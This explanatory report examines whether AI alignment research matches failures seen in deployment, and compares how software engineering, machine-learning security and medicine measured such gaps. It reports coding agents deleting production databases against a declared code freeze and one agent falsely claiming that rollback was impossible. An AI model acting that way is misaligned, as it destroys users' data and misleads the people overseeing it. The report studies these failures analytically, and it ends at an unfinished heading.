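# Does alignment research study the failures that occur in deployed AI systems? How to measure the gap and how other fields have closed theirs

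## The question and the terms needed to answer it

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems act as their developers and users intend. Observers disagree about whether it addresses the failures encountered by practitioners, the people who build, deploy, operate or rely on those systems in real use. Settling the question requires measuring what researchers study, recording what goes wrong in deployment (use by real people for real purposes outside the laboratory), and comparing the two.

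### One failure and the research around it

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was testing Replit's AI coding agent. A coding agent is a language model that can use tools to edit files and run commands by itself. Lemkin described what he wanted in plain English and the agent wrote the software, a practice known as vibe coding. After nine days the agent deleted the production database, which held the live data. SaaStr counted 1,206 executive records and nearly 1,200 company profiles among the deleted data. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period in which nothing may change, and had repeated the order in eleven warnings in capital letters. The agent then wrote that a rollback, a return to an earlier saved state, was impossible. This was false, and Lemkin recovered the data manually (Fortune, 2025).

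The record is shaky even for such a public case. *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), an AI-written entry in the OECD's incident monitor, describes the data loss as permanent. The Stack, a technology news site, noted that Lemkin never posted his exact prompts, that Replit's quick-start guide had described the rollback feature all along, and that "production" overstated the importance of a pet project. The best-known explanation, that the agent "panicked" when some database queries returned no results, comes from the agent's own output. That output is poor evidence of a cause, especially since the agent had just produced a false statement about rollback.

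Which research, if any, took aim at this failure? Several works from 2026 have some claim. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, cite the deletion as a reason to stop judging agents by their average success rate. They propose a separate safety score:

safety = 1 − (share of tasks in which the agent breaks a constraint) × (average severity of those breaches)

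The worst breaches have a severity of 1. An agent that destroys a database in one task out of a hundred and commits no breach in the other 99 therefore scores 0.99, which looks very good. For that reason, Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score and treat any decline in it separately.

Other researchers studied the behaviour itself. Qu, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, built a benchmark, a fixed set of test tasks, for agents that do more than the user asked, such as deleting unrelated files. *SNARE* (2026) presents a method for generating test scenarios that provoke the same behaviour, and cites the Replit incident. *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (2026) tests agents on real database engines, using tasks whose hazards are not stated in the prompt. In one task, the agent is told only that the disk is 95% full.

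Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, came closest, because they rebuilt the incident. Their agent has to repair a broken search function under a declared code freeze. The project's test suite recreates a table in the live database, so an agent that runs the tests to check its repair wipes 1,206 rows. The control copy differs only in that its tests use a temporary database. Current models wiped the rows in about half of the sessions with the shared database and in none of the 15 control sessions. This is good evidence that sharing the database is dangerous, but weaker evidence about what happened to Lemkin, because on SaaStr's account the agent ran destructive commands directly, after the empty queries, and not as a side effect of testing.

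Whether these works count as alignment research depends on the definition. Rabanser and colleagues put value alignment outside their scope, Qu and colleagues call overeager action an authorization problem, and Wang and colleagues write about security incidents. Yet the agent plainly departed from the user's intentions when it made a disastrous change after the user wanted none. A survey that counted only papers with "alignment" in the title would miss all of these works, while one that used the definition at the top of this section would include them. Both choices are defensible, but they produce different gaps, so anyone who reports a gap must also report what they counted as alignment research.

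### What alignment research covers

Published definitions of alignment vary in breadth. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) defines it in its glossary as a system's propensity to use its capabilities in line with human intentions, values or norms, where the humans may be developers, users, a particular community or society as a whole. This is broader than the narrow meaning of alignment, which is doing what developers and users intend, and it brings in disputes about whose values should count. The report covers reliability in a separate chapter and defines it as the extent to which a system "functions as intended by the developer or user". That is nearly the same as alignment in the narrow sense, so the Replit deletion is a failure of both.

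Alignment research has five main branches. In training on human preferences, people rate a model's outputs and developers train the model to produce the kind that people rate highly; the standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback. Interpretability is the study of a model's inner workings to find out why it produced a given output. Red-teaming means searching for weaknesses, often for inputs that make a model misbehave. Evaluation is systematic testing, before or after release, of what a system can do, how well it does it and what effects it might have. Scalable oversight means finding ways to help people judge work that is too complex for them to check alone, usually with assistance from another AI system.

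These branches are methods, but practitioners encounter failure modes, which are recurring ways a system goes wrong, such as ignoring an instruction or reporting a success that never happened. A red-teaming paper might study agents that break a code freeze or chatbots that explain how to make a weapon. Knowing what percentage of the literature is red-teaming therefore gives almost no information about whether anyone is working on Lemkin's problem. To find out, someone has to record which failure each paper studies.

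### Whose failure is it?

The word "practitioner" can obscure differences between groups, as the Replit case shows. This report therefore distinguishes between model developers, engineers who build products on top of models, safety and abuse teams, and end users.

According to The Stack, Lemkin's agent ran on two models developed by Anthropic rather than Replit, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. A developer in Anthropic's position would probably pick out the broken instruction and the false statement about rollback, because further training might change those behaviours.

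Replit's engineers build on models that others made, which makes them what Bengio and colleagues call downstream developers. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, described the event as an agent in development deleting data from the production database, something that "should never be possible". In this description, the fault lies in the infrastructure around the model. Lemkin hadn't realised that his test version and his live application used the same database. Masad announced automatic separation of development and production databases, better rollback, and a mode in which the agent can plan but not act. Replit's documentation now describes the two databases as running on different infrastructure.

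A safety or abuse team watches for attackers, misuse and policy breaches. Lemkin's case had no attacker, and the agent had working access to the database. *The Vulnerability With No CVE* (2026) describes a similar case at an unnamed organisation, where two coding agents issued commands to delete tables on production systems. The tables turned out to be scratch copies that a developer meant to rebuild. Reviewers found the actions authorised and harmless, so they weren't security incidents under the organisation's criteria. The Replit deletion would surely have counted under such criteria because it did damage, but the same command might not have appeared in the incident figures if the agent had run it on a table nobody needed.

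Lemkin, the end user, complained that the tool "ignores all orders and deletes your database" and that its output misled him afterwards. A user sees disobedience and a false report, and has little reason to care which company's component produced them. People whose details were in the database also had a stake, although they never used the agent. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1152* lists end users of the SaaStr database among those harmed.

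Whether the problem is solved depends on whose description is used. SaaStr credited the separation of databases with removing its biggest exposure, but objected that a planning mode would not truly enforce a code freeze. Replit has therefore largely fixed the failure the engineers described, but an important part of the failure the user described remains. The description also affects which research seems relevant. Software at the AI Incident Database filed the case under "lack of capability or robustness", which would lead an analyst to research on making models more competent, while Lemkin's own words would lead the analyst to research on obedience and honesty. A study that reports what "practitioners" need therefore has to say which ones, because the choice can change its findings.

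### Topic gaps, evidence gaps and uptake gaps

Research and practice can differ in at least three ways, and people who say research ignores real problems often don't specify which one they mean.

A topic gap is a difference between the subjects researchers study and the failures practitioners meet. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey of work on keeping coding agents within bounds, offers a possible example. Its category for agents that take unrequested actions on legitimate tasks contains one paper, whose headline result matches that of Qu and colleagues. There are at least two such papers, because *SNARE*, which appeared two months before the survey, deals with the same behaviour but isn't in the category. The survey's low count therefore doesn't establish that researchers neglect this kind of behaviour, which can cause people to lose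 data. To establish a topic gap, an analyst has to count papers and failures under the same categories, and search widely enough that a low count reflects a lack of research rather than missed papers. If the gap is real and unwelcome, the remedy is to change what researchers work on, through funding, hiring or published agendas. The gap may be acceptable, since some research ought to address failures before practitioners meet them.

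An evidence gap exists where researchers study the right subject, but through benchmarks or model internals rather than people or deployed systems. *Overeager Coding Agents* studies unrequested actions and found that the prompt's wording greatly affects the result. When the prompt for Anthropic's Claude Code stated what the agent was authorised to do, the agent overstepped in 0.0% of the paired scenarios. Without that statement, it overstepped in 17.1%. Which rate is closer to what users experience depends on how they write their prompts, and no benchmark contains that information. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a guide to running such agents, similarly warns that strong benchmark results "do not establish a production incident rate". Bengio and colleagues point out that some problems may show up only in real use.

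Counting papers by topic cannot detect an evidence gap, because the topic already has papers. An analyst has to open each paper and record whether it studied benchmark results, a model's internals, human participants or a deployed system. To close the gap, researchers need usage logs, incident reports and access to working systems, which are held mostly by companies. Another benchmark would add to the literature without closing the gap.

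An uptake gap exists where relevant research is available but the people who deploy systems do not use it. Bengio and colleagues list sandboxing, which means preventing an agent from acting directly on the outside world, as an effective way to limit harm, and human approval of an agent's actions as another safeguard. In the organisation described in *The Vulnerability With No CVE*, three developers had switched off the approval step because the confirmations interrupted their work and slowed the agents. Their machines also held credentials that gave access to production databases. New research on approval steps would not have helped these developers, because they had turned the step off. *The Vulnerability With No CVE* acknowledges that one vignette cannot show how common this is.

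A similar failure occurred elsewhere nine months after the Replit case. According to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an agent in the code editor Cursor deleted the live data and all the backups of PocketOS, a platform for rental businesses, and caused a 30-hour outage. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* describes what is evidently the same event and adds that one set of credentials gave access to both the live database and the backup store.

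To find an uptake gap, researchers have to ask deployers what they know and inspect how they configure their systems. The remedies are mostly changes to products and rules. For example, Replit made separate databases the default, which works even for customers who have never heard of the issue. However, an apparent uptake gap may be partly an evidence gap, because a deployer may ignore a safeguard after finding the evidence for it thin. According to the guide, the evidence for the containment practices it recommends consists of incident reports and accounts from single organisations, with no controlled comparison.

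### The order of work

Other fields have faced this problem before, so the first step is to look at how they measured their own gaps and what went wrong when they did. The second is to count what alignment research studies, using a stated definition of the field. The third is to record failures in deployment, drawing on incident databases (public collections of reported cases) and on sources that catch what those databases miss. The two sets of numbers then need a common set of categories so that they can be compared. If a difference remains, someone still has to judge whether it is a mistake and, where relevant research exists, check whether deployers use it. Choosing a remedy comes last, because a funder who starts there risks paying for more papers on code freezes when customers' agents still have access to the live database.

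## How software engineering, machine-learning security and medicine measured their own gaps

Researchers in several applied fields have checked whether their work matches the problems people have. Software engineering researchers asked practitioners to rate papers. Machine-learning security researchers compared the attackers described in papers with real attackers. Medical researchers compared the treatments being tested in trials with the ones patients and clinicians wanted tested, and compared research spending on each disease with the harm it causes. Most of the headline numbers depend heavily on an early choice in the method, such as who wrote a paper's one-sentence summary or which diseases were included in the sample.

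### Asking engineers to rate research

*How Practitioners Perceive the Relevance of Software Engineering Research* (Lo, Nagappan and Zimmermann, 2015) covers 571 papers published between 2009 and 2014 at two of the field's main general conference series, the International Conference on Software Engineering (ICSE) and Foundations of Software Engineering (FSE). Working engineers would not read that many papers, so Lo summarized each one in a few sentences, usually taken from the abstract. Nagappan checked the summaries, and a small group of practitioners tested them. One summary describes a technique that groups similar call stack traces (records of the functions a program was in the middle of running) to help analysts find performance bugs with a large impact, such as long delays for many users.

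The raters were Microsoft employees in technical roles, picked at random from the staff database. To decide how many to invite, Lo and colleagues used a simple formula:

invitations = (papers × ratings wanted per paper) ÷ (summaries per participant × expected response rate)

The researchers wanted 30 ratings for each paper, planned to show each person 40 summaries and guessed that 15% would respond. They therefore needed 2,855 invitations, which they rounded up to 3,000. 512 people responded (17%) and supplied 17,913 ratings. A little over half of the respondents were developers, and most of the rest were testers or program managers.

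Each participant answered the question "In your opinion, how important are the following pieces of research?" The possible answers were Essential, Worthwhile, Unimportant, Unwise and I Don't Understand. The main measure is the share of positive ratings:

positive share = (Essential + Worthwhile) ÷ (Essential + Worthwhile + Unimportant + Unwise)

The positive share came to 71%, with 20% of ratings Essential and 3.4% Unwise. This was encouraging for a field whose researchers often suspect their work is irrelevant. However, the 71% excludes the fifth answer, "I Don't Understand", which participants chose 2,745 times, or in 15.3% of all ratings. Including those answers lowers the positive share to about 60%. Leaving them out makes sense if confused participants had no opinion, but less sense if they were confused because the research was so far from anything in their jobs. One of the ten highest-rated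 ideas, an algorithm for a specialised kind of statistical inference, was ranked on ratings from only 14 people because so many others couldn't follow the summary.

The score also varied with participants' experience and role. The least experienced quarter gave 75% positive ratings, compared with 64% from the most experienced quarter. Testers were more positive than developers, and managers were more critical than the people who worked under them. These differences are not enormous, but surveying only the most experienced people would show a noticeably worse match between research and practice than surveying only the least experienced.

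Lo and colleagues asked participants why they had called an idea unwise, and 173 people explained. The team wrote each answer on a card and sorted the cards into eight groups, without fixing the categories in advance. Some people saw no need for the proposed tool, or could think of no use for the findings of an empirical study. Others doubted that results from a few systems would apply to theirs, or thought a tool's benefits would not justify the effort or expense. Several disputed an assumption. One said that a piece of research relied on requirements and design documents, which most projects no longer have. The remaining groups distrusted the underlying technology ("UML is half dead!", wrote one participant about a notation for drawing software designs), preferred to solve a different problem or use a different solution, or expected side effects, such as developers getting careless because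 an automatic repair tool would fix their mistakes.

These comments are arguably more useful than the field's overall score of 71%. A researcher can't do much with that score, but can change a project after learning that the documents don't exist. The comments also show the limits of asking a single company. Lo and colleagues had to throw out answers that rejected an idea only because it didn't use Microsoft technology.

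They then checked whether the ratings tracked citations, the usual academic measure of importance. For papers from FSE 2009 and ICSE 2010, which were old enough to have gathered citations, the rank correlation was −0.07 with the Essential share and −0.13 with the positive share, on a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship. Neither figure differed significantly from zero. Practitioners liked a technique that finds leaks and shows developers where to fix them, while researchers preferred to cite a study of whether recorded bug fixes fairly represent all bug fixes. That study is about how to do research properly, so it's reasonable that other researchers need it and engineers don't. The average paper had only about 27 usable ratings, and the noise in such small samples pulls a correlation towards zero, so the check could have missed a weak relationship. Still, citation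 counts are a poor stand-in for what practitioners think.

Lo and colleagues spent only about 80 hours on the summaries and the survey, another 40 hours setting up the analysis, and $424 on software and gift certificates. They closed the survey after eight days. They proposed that conferences run such a survey every year, with a panel drawn from many companies. A decade later, Lo and Zimmermann (2025) gave a talk with the same title as the paper in FSE's Test of Time Award session.

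### How much depends on the summary

Carver, Dieste and colleagues (2016), in *How Practitioners Perceive the Relevance of ESEM Research*, repeated the survey with papers from ESEM, a conference on empirical software engineering, which uses data to study how people develop software. They obtained 9,941 ratings of 156 papers from 437 practitioners, of whom roughly 230 worked at Microsoft and 100 at the engineering company ABB. Of the ratings, 67% were positive, and a paper's share of positive ratings again had almost no correlation with its citations (0.07). The share was 69% for papers with a co-author from industry and 65% for the rest, but the difference wasn't significant.

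Carver and colleagues tested their own method by preparing two summaries of every paper and showing them to participants at random. For 95 papers, one of the two came from the paper's own authors. The authors' summaries earned 70% positive ratings and the research team's 64%. For the remaining papers, the team wrote a simple version and a detailed one that added the type of study and who took part in it. The simple version earned 68% positive ratings and the detailed one 63%, presumably because some details made the research less impressive to raters, such as learning that a study of system diagrams used undergraduates. Both differences were statistically significant.

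The difference was much larger for some papers. A paper on how to price software projects ranked ninth with one summary and 302nd, close to the bottom, with the other. Some of this is luck. Only 23 people gave usable ratings to the version that ranked ninth, and any summary that reaches the top ten has probably been shown to unusually favourable raters, so the other summary of the same paper will tend to rank lower. The average difference of five or six points is a safer estimate of the effect of wording. That is still larger than the gap between the first survey's 71% and the second's 67%, so those two figures are not good evidence that one conference is more relevant than another.

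In *How do Practitioners Perceive the Relevance of Requirements Engineering Research?*, Franch, Mendez and colleagues (2020) tried to control the wording by summarising 435 papers with a template that stated the type of work, its purpose and the practical benefit its authors expected. Requirements engineering is the work of establishing what software is supposed to do, so it somewhat resembles the problem of getting an AI system to do what its users intend. In the protocol, published under the same main title, Franch, Méndez Fernández and colleagues (2017) explain that they wrote the summaries themselves so that an author's skill at promoting their own work wouldn't affect the score.

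The team also planned in the protocol to invite only people they knew, partly to track the response rate. The final survey went out through mailing lists, professional networks and social media, so nobody can calculate a response rate, and people who already cared about requirements research were probably more likely to answer. About 154 practitioners supplied 2,164 ratings, with a median of five per summary. Five ratings are far too few to judge a paper, so Franch and colleagues analysed topics instead.

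Their article sets the three surveys side by side:

| Field surveyed | Papers | Essential | Worthwhile | Unimportant | Unwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General software engineering (2015) | 571 | 20.0% | 51.0% | 25.6% | 3.4% |
| Empirical software engineering (2016) | 156 | 17.6% | 48.8% | 29.2% | 4.6% |
| Requirements engineering (2020) | 435 | 24.2% | 46.3% | 25.3% | 4.2% |

The rows are remarkably similar. Franch and colleagues take this to mean that practitioners' opinion of research doesn't depend on the particular topic. But 70% may just be the usual result when a researcher shows people a tidy sentence about some research and offers "worthwhile" as an answer. All three teams used summaries of peer-reviewed papers. None included invented or deliberately pointless studies for comparison, so nobody knows what a useless paper would score, and 70% would be a poor result if that score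 were 60%.

Differences within a survey are more informative, because the same raters score every paper on the same scale. In the requirements survey, 43% of ratings for research on the general quality of requirements were Essential, compared with 7% for research on goal models, which are diagrams of what a system is meant to achieve. Goal models are a popular research subject, so this looks like a topic gap, although the percentages come from only 37 and 56 ratings respectively. Respondents also preferred studies of working professionals to studies of students, and four of them complained about student subjects. This preference concerns the evidence gap, because respondents judged studies of the same question differently depending on who the participants were.

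The positive share in the survey fell from 76% for papers published in 2010 to 65% for those from 2016. Franch and colleagues suggest that papers may have become overspecialised, or that industry needs time to absorb new ideas. If industry does need time, the 2016 papers would have scored better a few years later, and any field rated on its newest work will look less relevant than it is.

*How do Practitioners Perceive the Relevance of Software Architecture Research?* (Cavalcante, Nakagawa and colleagues, 2025) used the same format on a smaller scale, interviewing 12 experienced practitioners about 96 papers on software architecture, the high-level structure of systems. Most considered the research necessary. The complaints were familiar ones about unclear practical contributions, solutions tied to one context, and little improvement on what industry already had. The sample is too small for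 meaningful percentages, but interviews let researchers ask participants what they meant.

### The papers nobody wrote

None of these ratings can detect missing research, because practitioners can only rate papers that exist. Suppose a field has 500 sensible papers on testing and none on the failure that costs companies the most money. Its practitioners would find most of the 500 papers worthwhile, and the field would get an excellent score.

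Carver and colleagues partly dealt with this by asking participants which problems researchers should tackle first. In the 163 usable answers, requirements came up 21 times, productivity 16, and code quality and communication 15 each. The team then looked for problems that matched the nine papers behind the top-rated summaries, and found clear matches for seven. Detecting neglect requires starting with the needs and counting the papers for each. The team instead started with research people liked and looked for a need it met, which a category as broad as "productivity" will usually provide.

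A few researchers have compared practitioners' needs with published research. Kochhar, Xia and colleagues (2016), in *Practitioners' expectations on automated fault localization*, studied what engineers expect from tools that find the code responsible for a bug, and compared those expectations with five years of papers. *Impact of Software Engineering Research in Practice* (2022) mentions a similar study from 2017, in which Ivanov and colleagues surveyed software engineers and compared their answers with recent conference topics. Such comparisons can reveal missing research, but only about needs that practitioners can put into words.

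What practitioners say they need can also be hard to interpret. Respondents to the requirements survey made 157 suggestions for research. The most common subject was elicitation, or finding out what users want, which researchers have studied for decades. The research may have failed to solve the problem, or it may have solved parts of it without the respondents hearing about it, in which case the gap is in uptake and more papers won't help. Borowa, Zalewski and Madeyski (2026), in *How Software Engineering Research Overlooks Local Industry*, give some reason to suspect a gap in uptake. They point out that practitioners rarely consult research papers, and that in Poland, where they work, only employees of large international companies have access to the main subscription libraries.

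Borowa and colleagues also complain that researchers who do talk to industry overlook small local firms, such as Poland's many independent game studios. The rating surveys partly support this complaint, since the first drew its respondents only from Microsoft, and about three quarters of the second's came from Microsoft and ABB. A company with thousands of engineers and its own research division may well find academic work more relevant than a six-person studio does.

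Researchers are gloomier about their field than the people they surveyed. *Be a Partner, not a Bystander in Software Engineering Practice* (Rahman and Shah, 2026) analysed 280 responses to a survey of the software engineering research community. When asked what doesn't work in the field, 26% of respondents raised its impact or its relevance to practice, while only 9% mentioned those things when asked what works well. These results don't necessarily conflict with the 70% positive ratings, because the two surveys have little in common. Rahman and Shah's respondents included 149 tenured professors and just 16 practitioners, and they answered open questions about a whole field, so not mentioning a subject doesn't mean they were satisfied with it. An engineer can also find most individual papers worthwhile and still think that researchers as a group are ignoring something.

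Finally, a rating of a summary measures how much an idea appeals to people, not whether they use it. Lo and colleagues chose not to ask whether participants would adopt an idea, because adoption depends on tools, habits and training that a two-sentence summary can't convey. *Impact of Software Engineering Research in Practice*, by Kotti, Gousios and Spinellis, looked for evidence of use by analysing 4,354 patents that cite 1,690 software engineering papers. Companies at least pay for patents, but patents are an imperfect measure of practice, since firms patent things they never build and engineers adopt many ideas without patenting anything.

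### Comparing attackers in papers with real ones

Machine-learning security researchers have long known how to fool a classifier by changing its input very slightly, such as by adjusting pixels in an image until the system takes a stop sign for something else. They often choose the changes using the model's gradients, which indicate how each small change to the input would shift the output. Whether such an attack matters in practice depends on the threat model, the set of assumptions about what an attacker wants, knows and has access to. For example, an attacker who can only see a login page can't use an attack that requires the model's internal parameters.

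Kumar and colleagues interviewed people at 28 organisations for *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (2020) and found that 25 lacked the right tools to secure their machine-learning systems, although the literature on attacks and defences was already huge. In *"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients"* (2023), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues combined industry case studies with a review of recent papers at the top security conferences. They argued that real attackers mostly get past machine-learning systems with simple tricks. For example, a phisher can alter a company's logo on a fake page and see if the page gets through. On this account, security teams had sensibly put other things ahead of defences against gradient-based attacks.

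Kathrin Grosse led two quantitative surveys. For one of them, *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2023), she and her colleagues asked 139 practitioners about attacks they had seen or feared. Those who already knew something about machine-learning security perceived the threats differently. This makes practitioners' worries harder to use as a measure of real danger, because some of those worries come from reading the research.

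The later survey, *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2024), avoids much of this problem because practitioners described their own systems rather than judging research or guessing at threats. Grosse and colleagues listed what each of the six most studied types of attack requires and asked 271 practitioners how they used AI. They found that all six threat models applied somewhere in practice, so the attacks researchers study are not imaginary. But researchers often assumed that attackers had access to information that outsiders frequently don't have.

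A count of papers by topic would have missed this mismatch, because there are papers about attacks on machine-learning systems. The mismatch is in their assumptions, which makes it a kind of evidence gap.

Evidence about current attackers is good evidence about what to defend against this year, but weaker evidence about what to study. Attackers use simple tricks because they work. If defenders block those tricks, some attackers will presumably turn to harder methods, and research that looked impractical will start to look prescient. Case studies may also miss subtle attacks, which leave less obvious traces than crude ones.

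### Comparing trials with what patients want

In medicine, the best-known comparison is by Tallon, Chard and Dieppe (2000), who set published studies of treatments for knee osteoarthritis against the priorities of patients, rheumatologists, physiotherapists and general practitioners. According to *Patients', clinicians' and the research communities' priorities for treatment research* (Crowe, Fenton and colleagues, 2015), the vast majority of the studies were drug trials, for which neither patients nor clinicians had much enthusiasm. Both groups wanted rigorous evaluation of physiotherapy and surgery, and of education and coping strategies that might help people live with the condition.

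The design is simple and rather strong. It compares researchers and patients on the same disease, so the difference between them can't arise from considering different diseases. It also starts with needs, so it can detect needed research that nobody has done. Its obvious weakness is that it covers only one disease, and the result may not hold for others.

Crowe and colleagues tested whether the pattern held more widely, using a new source, the James Lind Alliance, which brings patients, carers and clinicians together to agree on the most important unanswered questions about treating a condition. By March 2013 it had done this for 14 conditions, including asthma, stroke, eczema, schizophrenia and pressure ulcers. The lists contained 149 priorities, which mentioned 126 treatments. To compare these priorities with actual research, they drew random samples of registered studies that had recruited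 patients in the United Kingdom, 879 non-commercial and 803 commercial, and classified the treatments in both the priorities and the studies.

Drugs, vaccines and similar products made up 18% of the treatments in the priorities. In non-commercial trials the figure was 37%, and in commercial trials 86%. At the other end, a broad group that included education, psychological and physical therapies, exercise, diet and the organisation of care made up 59% of the treatments in the priorities and 2.6% of those in commercial trials. (For non-commercial trials the published percentage is 32%, though the count printed beside it works out at 29%.)

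Drugs were twice as prominent in non-commercial trials as in the priorities, even though public funders and charities have no product to sell. This is more interesting than the result for commercial trials, since drug companies can be expected to test drugs. However, several features of the method inflate the difference.

The first is the mixture of conditions. Crowe and colleagues selected trials by date and country, and their stated criteria don't restrict the trials to the 14 conditions in the priority lists. Those conditions include cleft palate, tinnitus and urinary incontinence, and only one cancer. If cancer makes up a larger share of trials in general, and cancer research involves more drugs, then part of the difference comes from which diseases are on each side. Crowe and colleagues covered many diseases instead of one, which gave them a much larger sample but lost the close match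 that made the arthritis study convincing.

The categories are also a problem. When a priority named no particular treatment, Crowe and colleagues classified it as "other", which is in the same broad group as exercise and education. Their example is a question about which treatments could reduce weight gain in schizophrenia, which counts towards the 59% even though a drug trial could answer it.

Another caveat is that the partnerships, before voting on priorities, remove any question that an up-to-date review of the evidence has already settled. If decades of trials have settled many drug questions, the remaining questions will lean towards other topics, and the low share of drugs in the priorities will partly reflect what past research has already answered. Crowe and colleagues mention another bias: a trial registry may miss other kinds of research that would suit some of the priorities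 better, so it may undercount work on non-drug treatments.

The mismatch remains despite these problems. The difference between 18% and 86% would remain even if many items were recoded, and the arthritis study, which doesn't mix conditions, found a mismatch in the same direction. The difference between 18% and 37% is less certain, and it matters most to a public funder.

Crowe and colleagues suggest that researchers with no commercial interest prefer to study drugs because drug trials are usually easier to design and interpret than trials of psychotherapy or new ways of running a clinic. They also describe an earlier study by Chalmers and colleagues of randomised trials funded by the main non-commercial British funders between 1980 and 2002. Funders that mostly responded to researchers' own proposals supported trials concentrated on drugs, cancer and heart disease, while those that identified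 priorities before calling for proposals supported trials covering many more treatments and health problems. The two groups of funders had different remits, which may explain part of the difference, but the contrast suggests that some of the gap comes from who chooses the research questions.

### Setting research against the burden of disease

Another way to define need is to measure harm rather than collect opinions. *The Relation between Funding by the National Institutes of Health and the Burden of Disease* (Gross, Anderson and Powe, 1999) compared how much the main American public funder of medical research spent on 29 conditions with six measures of the harm those conditions caused.

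The answer depended on the measure. Spending had no significant relation to how many people had a disease, how many new cases there were, or how many days patients spent in hospital. It had a weak relation to the number of deaths (a correlation of 0.40) and to years of life lost (0.42). The strongest relation (0.62) was with disability-adjusted life years, which add the years lost to early death to the years lived with disability, weighted by how severe the disability is. Critics who say that funding ignored public health and defenders of the funder could therefore both cite the same article accurately by choosing different measures.

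Gross and colleagues also used the three measures that predicted funding to calculate each disease's expected funding. Whether some diseases looked generously funded or underfunded depended on the measure. By all three measures, though, AIDS, breast cancer, diabetes and dementia were generously funded, while chronic lung disease, conditions around birth and peptic ulcers were relatively underfunded.

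*Exploring why global health needs are unmet by research efforts* (Yegros-Yegros, van de Klippe et al., 2020) compared publications with disease burden worldwide. It found that diseases of rich countries attract far more research, relative to the harm they do, than diseases of poor ones. The explanations it examined were where research takes place, what industry funds, and which work earns researchers prestige. Publications are easier to count worldwide than funding, but they are a rough measure of research effort because one paper may report a few days' work and another a ten-year trial.

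A major advantage of burden over surveys is that it counts people who have never heard of a research agenda, including those too poor or too ill to answer a questionnaire. But burden doesn't account for tractability. A disease that does twice as much harm as another shouldn't necessarily get twice the money. There may be no promising idea to fund, or a cheap treatment may already exist but not reach patients, as with many infections in poor countries. The next million dollars should go where it will prevent the most harm, and burden is only part of that calculation. A low ratio of research to burden is a good reason to look more closely at a disease, but it doesn't by itself justify more funding.

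### What alignment research can borrow

The threat-model comparison transfers best to alignment research. An analyst can replace the attacker's knowledge and access with the conditions under which a study tests an AI system: what tools the system has, what it can delete, and what the prompt says about permission. Practitioners can then report how their own systems compare, without reading any research. Prompt wording made a large difference in the tests by Qu and colleagues, so a survey of how people write their prompts would be a good and inexpensive place to start.

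Rating surveys would be nearly as easy to copy, but they would need changes to be worth copying. Every paper should have two summaries by different people, to show how much wording affects the ratings. The list should include some worthless studies, to establish what a bad score looks like, and some studies that nobody has done, based on reported failures. For example, practitioners could rate "a test of whether coding agents still obey a code freeze after hours of work", which may be missing from current research. The survey should also report results separately for each group of respondents, since a developer at an AI company and a user who has lost a database are unlikely to rate the same things highly. With 300 papers, 30 ratings for each, 20 summaries per person and a 15% response rate, the formula from the Microsoft survey gives 3,000 invitations. Surveying model developers, product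 engineers, safety teams and end users separately would take 12,000, and there is no staff database of end users to draw from.

The arthritis study is a better template from medicine than its larger successor. An analyst could pick one kind of deployment, such as coding agents or customer-service chatbots, and compare the failures its users want fixed with the research on that kind of system. Pooling all deployments would recreate the problem of mixed conditions, because it would compare research mostly about chatbots with complaints about coding agents. Alignment research also has no equivalent of a trial registry, which lists studies before they have results. Published papers are the main substitute, and they leave out whatever companies keep private.

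Burden is the hardest measure to apply to AI failures because there is no accepted unit for comparing Lemkin's deleted records, PocketOS's 30-hour outage and a chatbot's bad medical advice. The number of reported incidents is a poor substitute, for much the same reason that the number of patients was a poor guide to the harm done by a disease. An analyst who still wants to rank failures by harm should use several measures, as Gross and colleagues did, and put most trust in the gaps that appear under all of them.

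## Counting what alignment research studies

Bibliometrics measures a research field by counting and classifying its publications, authors and citations. The results depend heavily on which publications a study includes, how it defines the field, who or what classifies each paper, and whether it counts papers, fractions of papers or citations. Four large studies made these choices differently and reached conclusions that seem to contradict each other. All four count "AI safety" research, which overlaps with alignment research but can be broader or narrower.

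### Which publications to include

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) selected papers by institution, covering generative-AI research by authors at five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. Most of it came from OpenAlex, an open database of publications. OpenAlex had no Anthropic papers, so the team also took papers and research blog posts from Anthropic's and OpenAI's websites.

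*Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) selected papers by conference, using four conference series on machine learning, three on language processing and three on AI ethics. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) used a similar method with twelve venues. *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) searched two general indexes of academic literature for papers on AI containing words that begin with "safe", "robust" or "align". It added papers by following citations from 11 influential works, then cut 2,783 candidates to 383.

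| Study | Material searched | Safety papers | What counts as safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh | Two academic indexes, up to November 2023 | 383 | Work motivated by a need for safe AI and not tied to one application |
| Roytburg and Miller | 102,329 conference papers, 2020–2025 | 2,874, plus 609 that mix safety and ethics | Making advanced AI robust, reliable and likely to behave as intended |
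| Strauss and colleagues | 9,439 generative-AI papers from 11 institutions, 2020 to March 2025 | 1,178 | Reducing harms or making models more reliable, before or after release |
| Silva and Oduro | 69,290 conference papers, 2020–2025 | 2,182 | Aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems |

Selecting papers by institution works for comparing companies with universities, but it leaves out most of the world's researchers. Selecting by conference includes researchers from any institution, but only if they submit to conferences. None of these counts could include the works described earlier on agents that delete data or exceed their instructions, because those works date from 2026. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh closed their search less than a year after the release of ChatGPT, so we can learn very little about coding agents from their results.

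### How to define the field

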